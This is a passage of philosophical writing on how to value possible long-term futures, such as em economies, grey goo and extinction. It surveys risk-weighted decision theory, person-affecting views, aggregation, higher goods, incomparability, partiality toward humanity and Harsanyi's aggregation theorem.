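Risk weighting gives the happy future only about a fifth as much weight as the miserable one, although the happy future is a hundred times as probable. By expected value, a charity that cut the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 would add the equivalent of a billion years of very happy life. With risk weighting, funding a charity that raised the probability of a painless extinction by the same amount would be better. Pettigrew calls this level of risk aversion moderate, because someone with it would take 36 new species for certain over a coin toss between 100 and none.

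Pettigrew argues that even less cautious people may have to favour extinction when they choose for others. He imagines a mountaineer leading a roped party of eight up a dangerous slope. She can't consult the others, but she knows that three of them would want to turn back. He thinks she should turn back, which suggests that people who choose for a group should give extra weight to its more cautious members. Most people are risk-averse and future people probably will be too, so anyone who chooses on their behalf may have to favour extinction. Pettigrew doesn't endorse this conclusion. He expects many readers to treat it as a reason to reject the assumptions about value or morality that led to it, and says he doesn't know what we should conclude.

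*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh 2024) explains the climbing case differently. People may have a duty not to expose others to serious harm without their consent, and the leader would breach it by going on. The paper also shows that we can't always defer to the attitudes of future people, because our choices affect who those people are. Suppose a child born now would face a gamble between a very happy and a very unhappy life, and would grow up to be cautious. A different child, born ten years later, would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. If the child's own attitude decides the matter, then whichever child the parents have, they should have had the other.

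Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, raises a related problem. Respecting someone's attitude to risk seems to mean using it to judge how good their own prospects are. But a person who would exist in only some of the possible outcomes has no level of expected welfare, risk-weighted or otherwise.

The most practical reply is that extinction is a poor way to prevent a miserable future. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that, whatever our attitude to risk, any given cut in the probability of misery is better if it makes good futures more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. People are very unlikely to stop having children voluntarily, so attempts to cause extinction would probably involve wars or engineered diseases that could leave the survivors worse off. In the em world example, moving probability from the terrible future to the em world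 makes survival better than extinction once the chance of the terrible future falls below about 1 per cent.

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) concluded nearly the opposite of Pettigrew, that risk aversion strengthens the case for work on the long-term future because much of that work aims to prevent catastrophes. The disagreement is mostly about which outcome is worst. Risk aversion gives more reason to prevent extinction if extinction is the worst outcome, but it can count against ensuring survival if some futures are much worse than extinction.

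Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that under common assumptions about how people plan, Buchak's theory and expected utility theory support roughly the same choices over a lifetime, because people should assess long courses of action instead of single choices. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, rejects arguments of this kind. Even if such arguments work for ordinary bets, it is hard to see how later choices could average out the loss from a bet that ends in extinction.

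### Only the people alive now

On person-affecting views, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. Greaves and MacAskill note that on such views, the loss of future generations is at worst neutral. Grey goo is then bad because it kills eight billion people. If they lose an average of 40 years of life each, the total loss is 3.2 × 10^11 years.

If only people alive now count, an em takeover that killed everyone would be as bad as grey goo, even if it produced ten trillion happy ems. If humans instead lived comfortably on the edges of the em economy, as Hanson hopes, the em world might be close to the best future they could have. On this scale, the em world could be worth anything from about 0 to about 1, depending on how the ems treat them.

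The main difficulty is that almost any large policy changes who meets whom, and so who is born. After a few centuries, the people alive might all be different from those who would have existed under another policy. If we used up the Earth's resources and left these people with lives barely worth living, we would not have made them worse off, since they would otherwise not exist. Greaves and MacAskill reject "narrow" person-affecting views, which treat futures with different people as incomparable, because under such views using up the resources is not worse than conserving them.

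"Wide" views avoid this problem by matching each person in the smaller population with someone in the larger one and comparing their welfare, even though they are different people. In the earlier comparison of ten billion people at 100 with ten trillion ems at 1, these views match the humans with ten billion of the ems. Each pair has a gap of 99, so the human world is better by 9.9 × 10^11, and the other ems don't count. On the total view, the em world was ten times as good as the human one.

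Many people with person-affecting views also think it is bad to create someone who will be miserable. In the em world where ten billion ems live in torment at −100, their suffering counts as −10^12, and the ten trillion happy ems can't offset any of it. Dropping happy new people from the sum can therefore lower R well below zero instead of setting it to zero. It also lowers K, the value of a future without catastrophe, because a large human future would probably include some miserable lives too.

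### Do small benefits add up?

In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), the philosopher John Taurek imagined having a drug that could save either one person who needed all of it or five people who each needed a fifth. He would toss a coin to decide. No one would lose more than their own life, so he did not consider five deaths a greater loss than one.

T. M. Scanlon allowed numbers to count when the harms on each side are similarly serious. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he described a technician who is trapped under equipment at a television station and getting painful electric shocks. We can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a football match. Scanlon thought we should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

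Suppose a policy would raise the welfare of each of ten trillion ems by 0.01 units and kill one human who would otherwise have had 100 more units of welfare. The ems would gain 10^11 units in total, a billion times what the human would lose, but on Scanlon's view the policy would still be wrong. If the ems' lives were at stake, however, each em would have as serious a complaint as the human, and the number of ems would matter.

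This limits what we may do to people for the sake of a large em population, but it doesn't measure how good such a population would be. An em we never create can't complain, so we can't use Scanlon's test to decide whether a world of ems is better than extinction.

Both views have awkward consequences. Someone who agrees with Taurek has trouble explaining why the death of eight billion people is worse than the death of one. Scanlon's view has trouble with risk. Suppose a device would slightly improve the life of each of ten trillion ems but had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing its user. Each em might sensibly want one, much as people drive to the beach despite the risk of a fatal crash. But if they all used it, about 10,000 would die. If small benefits can never outweigh deaths, we must forbid a device that every em wants. We could avoid this by judging the device by each em's prospects,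 but then small benefits can outweigh deaths after all.

### Could some goods outrank any number of others?

In *Well-Being* (1986), James Griffin argued that enough of one good can be worth more than any amount of another. Derek Parfit used a similar idea in the same year to resist the repugnant conclusion. He thought a world that lost Mozart and kept only "muzak and potatoes" would be worse than ours, however many people enjoyed them. He returned to a version of this view late in life.

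This may be the best argument for counting an em world as zero. Suppose that em lives contain only lesser goods. The em world is then better than extinction but worse than any gamble with a chance, however small, of a future that contains the higher goods. Valuing the em world at 0.001 would make it as good as a 1-in-1,000 chance of the best feasible future, which is too high. Any other positive value would also be too high, though zero is slightly too low because the em world is still better than extinction.

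A ranking that compares lesser goods only when higher goods are tied breaks the continuity condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how to represent such a ranking with a list of numbers instead of a single one. Here, the first number measures higher goods and the second measures lesser goods.

The argument applies much less clearly to Hanson's ems, who keep friendship and achievement. If these are higher goods, the em world might contain more of them than the human world. The argument fits Bostrom's conscious workers better, since they have lost friendship and art.

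The argument leads to a kind of fanaticism, even without an astronomical reward. Even one chance in 10^100 of a future with higher goods would be better than the certainty of ten trillion pleasant lives. We could also imagine replacing Mozart with very slightly worse music, again and again, until only muzak was left. At some step, no amount of extra music could make up for the small loss of quality, but it is hard to believe that any one step matters that much.

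We can avoid both problems by saying that higher goods are worth much more than lesser ones, but not infinitely more. Pettigrew tested this on his model by raising the value of the long happy future to allow for art and science. With r(p) = p^1.5, preventing extinction becomes the better choice once this future is worth somewhat more than 2.5 times its original value. With the slightly more cautious p^1.6, even multiplying the original value by 8 doesn't make preventing extinction the better choice.

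### Futures that we can't rank

Each view so far has ranked a human future and an em world, but perhaps neither is better and they aren't equally good either. Philosophers test for this by improving one option slightly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone compares a career in the army with a career as a priest and finds neither better. If the two were equally good, a small rise in army pay would make the army better. It doesn't seem to, so the careers weren't equally good.

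We can do the same with futures. Suppose neither a small, free human civilisation nor a vast em economy seems better to us. We then give every em an extra hour of leisure a month. This improves the em world, but it may still not seem better than the human one. If the two worlds really can't be ranked, there may be no gamble that is exactly as good as the em world, and so no number for it on the scale from 0 to 1.

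The test isn't conclusive. If we can't tell by eye which of two large jars holds more coins, adding one coin to the first won't help us tell, even though there is a correct answer. Our comparison of the two worlds might be equally rough. If so, the em world has a definite value that we don't know, and we can average over the possible values. If we think it equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.5, its expected value is about 0.25.

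Philosophers who reject this explanation disagree about what incomparability is. Some think that "better" is vague, so there is no definite answer about which option is better in such cases. Others think that the options can't be compared at all. Ruth Chang holds that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

We can still make some decisions without settling on a single number. The economist Robert Aumann showed how to represent an incomplete ranking by a set of value functions, each of which agrees with every comparison we are willing to make. In the earlier choice between a 10 and an 11 per cent chance of the best future, the first option was better if the em world was worth more than 0.011. If all the acceptable values for the em world lie between 0.02 and 0.5, the first option is better whichever one we use.

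Other cases depend on the rule we use. Suppose the only acceptable values for the em world are 0.001 and 0.5.

| Option | If the em world is worth 0.001 | If it is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A 20% chance of the best feasible future, otherwise extinction | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The em world for certain | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| A coin toss between these two options | 0.1005 | 0.35 |

One rule permits any option that is best on at least one acceptable valuation. It permits the gamble and the em world, but not the coin toss, which is never best. A looser rule forbids an option only if a single other option beats it on every acceptable valuation, so it permits all three. Under either rule, two reasonable people could make opposite choices about humanity's future without either making a mistake.

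### On the side of humanity

Even if a human future and an em world were equally good, someone might want to keep the human one. In "The Human Prejudice", Bernard Williams defended the special concern people have for other humans. He didn't think this concern resembled racism, and he denied that we could judge it from a point of view outside human life. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens proposing to run our affairs for the greater good, and thought that a human tempted to help them should expect to be asked which side they were on.

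Williams also thought that complete impartiality would be intolerable. In a passage that Kowalczyk and Venkatesh quote, he supposed that if we could take in every creature's suffering and were guided by it, we would annihilate the planet.

G. A. Cohen gave a different reason in "Rescuing Conservatism", arguing that people who value something have a reason to keep that very thing, even if they could replace it with something better. We would not melt down a fine statue just to cast a slightly finer one from the same bronze. Cohen thought this reason can be outweighed, so a large enough improvement could justify the loss.

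An expected-value calculation can include this reason by subtracting something for the loss of what already exists. Suppose K is 0.1 and we would exchange a human future of this value for an em world without humans only if the em world was worth at least 0.12. We would then subtract 0.02 for the loss of humanity. An em world that would otherwise be worth 0.01 falls to −0.01, and preventing it gains 0.11 instead of 0.09. But quiet extinction and grey goo also destroy humanity, so we must subtract at least 0.02 from them too. The em world is still at least 0.01 better than either. Cohen's argument therefore makes preventing an em takeover more important but doesn't make the takeover as bad as extinction.

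The em world might also preserve part of what Williams and Cohen wanted to protect, while grey goo would preserve none of it. An em remembers a human childhood and has human friendships and jokes, so some people would see it as one of us, though others would see it as a copy that had replaced the original.

Pettigrew doubts that humanity's survival is valuable regardless of what people do with it. He thinks we value human beings for what they can do, such as loving each other and making art, and in a long miserable future they would never get to do these things. If we owe it to past generations to carry on what they fought for, he thinks they too would have wanted humanity to continue only in a good way.

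The size of the future also limits how much difference partiality can make. Suppose we cared a million times as much about each person alive now as about each future person. Eight billion people would then count as much as 8 × 10^15 future people, which is a tiny fraction of the 10^52 lives that Bostrom thinks possible. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that plausible forms of partiality towards our contemporaries would undermine their case for focusing on the long term. Williams would probably reply that loyalty isn't a number by which we multiply other people's welfare. His view would then concern what we may do and leave open how good the em world is.

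### What it costs to stop weighting by probability

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence acts as if they were maximising the expected value of some scale. Rejecting expected value therefore means giving up at least one of these conditions. People who believe in higher goods give up continuity, with the results described above.

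Buchak's theory gives up independence, so a person's plans can conflict with their later choices. Suppose humanity has an 89 per cent chance of a future worth 0.5. In the other 11 per cent of cases, somebody must choose between a guarantee of 0.5 and a gamble with ten chances in eleven of the best feasible future and one in eleven of extinction. Before anyone knows whether the choice will arise, a person who squares probabilities values a plan to take the gamble at

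0.99² × 0.5 + 0.1² × 0.5 ≈ 0.495

A plan to take the guarantee is worth 0.5, so they plan to take it. But if the choice arises, the gamble is worth (10/11)², or about 0.83, so they want to gamble instead. Someone who maximises expected value prefers the gamble both when planning and when choosing.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh found that squaring can also make it seem wise to pass up a chance to gain a useful ability. In their example, there is a 70 per cent chance that our planet and another will both become utopias, and otherwise both will become dystopias. Someone who squares probabilities would reject this gamble on either planet. If humanity waits before ending its own existence, it has a 50 per cent chance of gaining the power to prevent civilisation on the other planet too. With a utopia worth 100 and a dystopia −100, going extinct now is worth −2 and waiting is worth −15.5. By this rule,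 humanity should go extinct now, even though waiting might let it prevent a gamble on the other planet that the rule also rejects.

Defenders of the theory can accept these results or argue that people should make a plan and stick to it. Pettigrew had once argued, as had Rachael Briggs, that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. Buchak (2015) replied to them both in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*.

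People who give up completeness face a different problem. Suppose we can't rank the human future against the em world, with or without the extra hour of leisure. It seems permissible to exchange the em world with the extra hour for the human future, and then to exchange the human future for the em world without the extra hour. But together these exchanges leave us with something worse than we started with. To avoid this, we have to let our past choices limit our later ones.

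### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The conditions so far cover how to weight the value of a future by its probability, but not how to add up the lives in it. Harsanyi's theorem, which came up earlier as a way to combine moral views, was originally about combining the interests of different people. In 1955, Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences and our overall ranking of prospects meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and that two prospects are equally good overall if everyone is indifferent between them. It follows that overall value is a weighted sum of each person's utility. If everyone counts equally and we can measure everyone's utility on the same scale, it is a plain sum.

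A case with two people shows how the argument works. Let W(a, b) be the overall value of an outcome that gives the first person a and the second b. A coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, and so does a guarantee of (0.5, 0.5). Both people are indifferent, so the coin toss and the guarantee are equally good overall:

½W(1, 0) + ½W(0, 1) = W(0.5, 0.5)

The same reasoning with other amounts and probabilities shows that W must be a weighted sum. An egalitarian may object that the guarantee is better because everyone ends up with something. But neither person has any reason of their own to prefer it, so the egalitarian has to say that one prospect can be better than another without being better for anyone.

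Risk-weighting also conflicts with Harsanyi's premises. Mogensen describes two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, whose winnings depend on which of a hundred lottery tickets someone draws.

| Ticket | First gamble | Second gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 |
| 90–99 | Afryea $5m, Beom-seok $1m | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $5m |
| 100 | Afryea $0, Beom-seok $1m | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 |

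Suppose that $1 million is worth 0.5 to each of them and $5 million is worth 1, and that both square probabilities. The second gamble is better for Afryea, by 0.5 to 0.495, and for Beom-seok, by 0.01 to 0.006. But whichever ticket comes up, both gambles pay the same two amounts and differ at most in who gets which. If we care only about how good the outcome is and treat people equally, we must be indifferent between the gambles, even though both people prefer the second.

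With ordinary expected utility, the conflict disappears. Afryea prefers the first gamble by 0.045 and Beom-seok prefers the second by 0.045, so the total is 0.6 either way.

Pettigrew replies that such conflicts can also arise for people who maximise expected total welfare. If Ann and Bob have different attitudes to risk, both can prefer one option even though the other is certain to produce more total welfare. This is a fair point against anyone who wants to respect people's actual attitudes to risk, but it doesn't apply to Mogensen's example, where both people have the same attitude.

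Harsanyi's theorem has two limits. Its utilities come from people's preferences between gambles, and we need a further argument to show that they measure how well those people's lives go. The theorem also assumes that the same people exist whatever happens. To apply it to ems who would exist in only some futures, we have to decide what level of welfare a new life must have to leave the value of the world unchanged. Setting that level at 0 gives the total view, on which adding ems with a welfare of 1 makes the world better. If we set it at 2, we get the earlier critical-level view, and adding the same ems makes the world worse. The theorem gives a strong reason to add up the interests of people who will exist anyway, but we can't use it to decide whether creating the ems would be good or bad.
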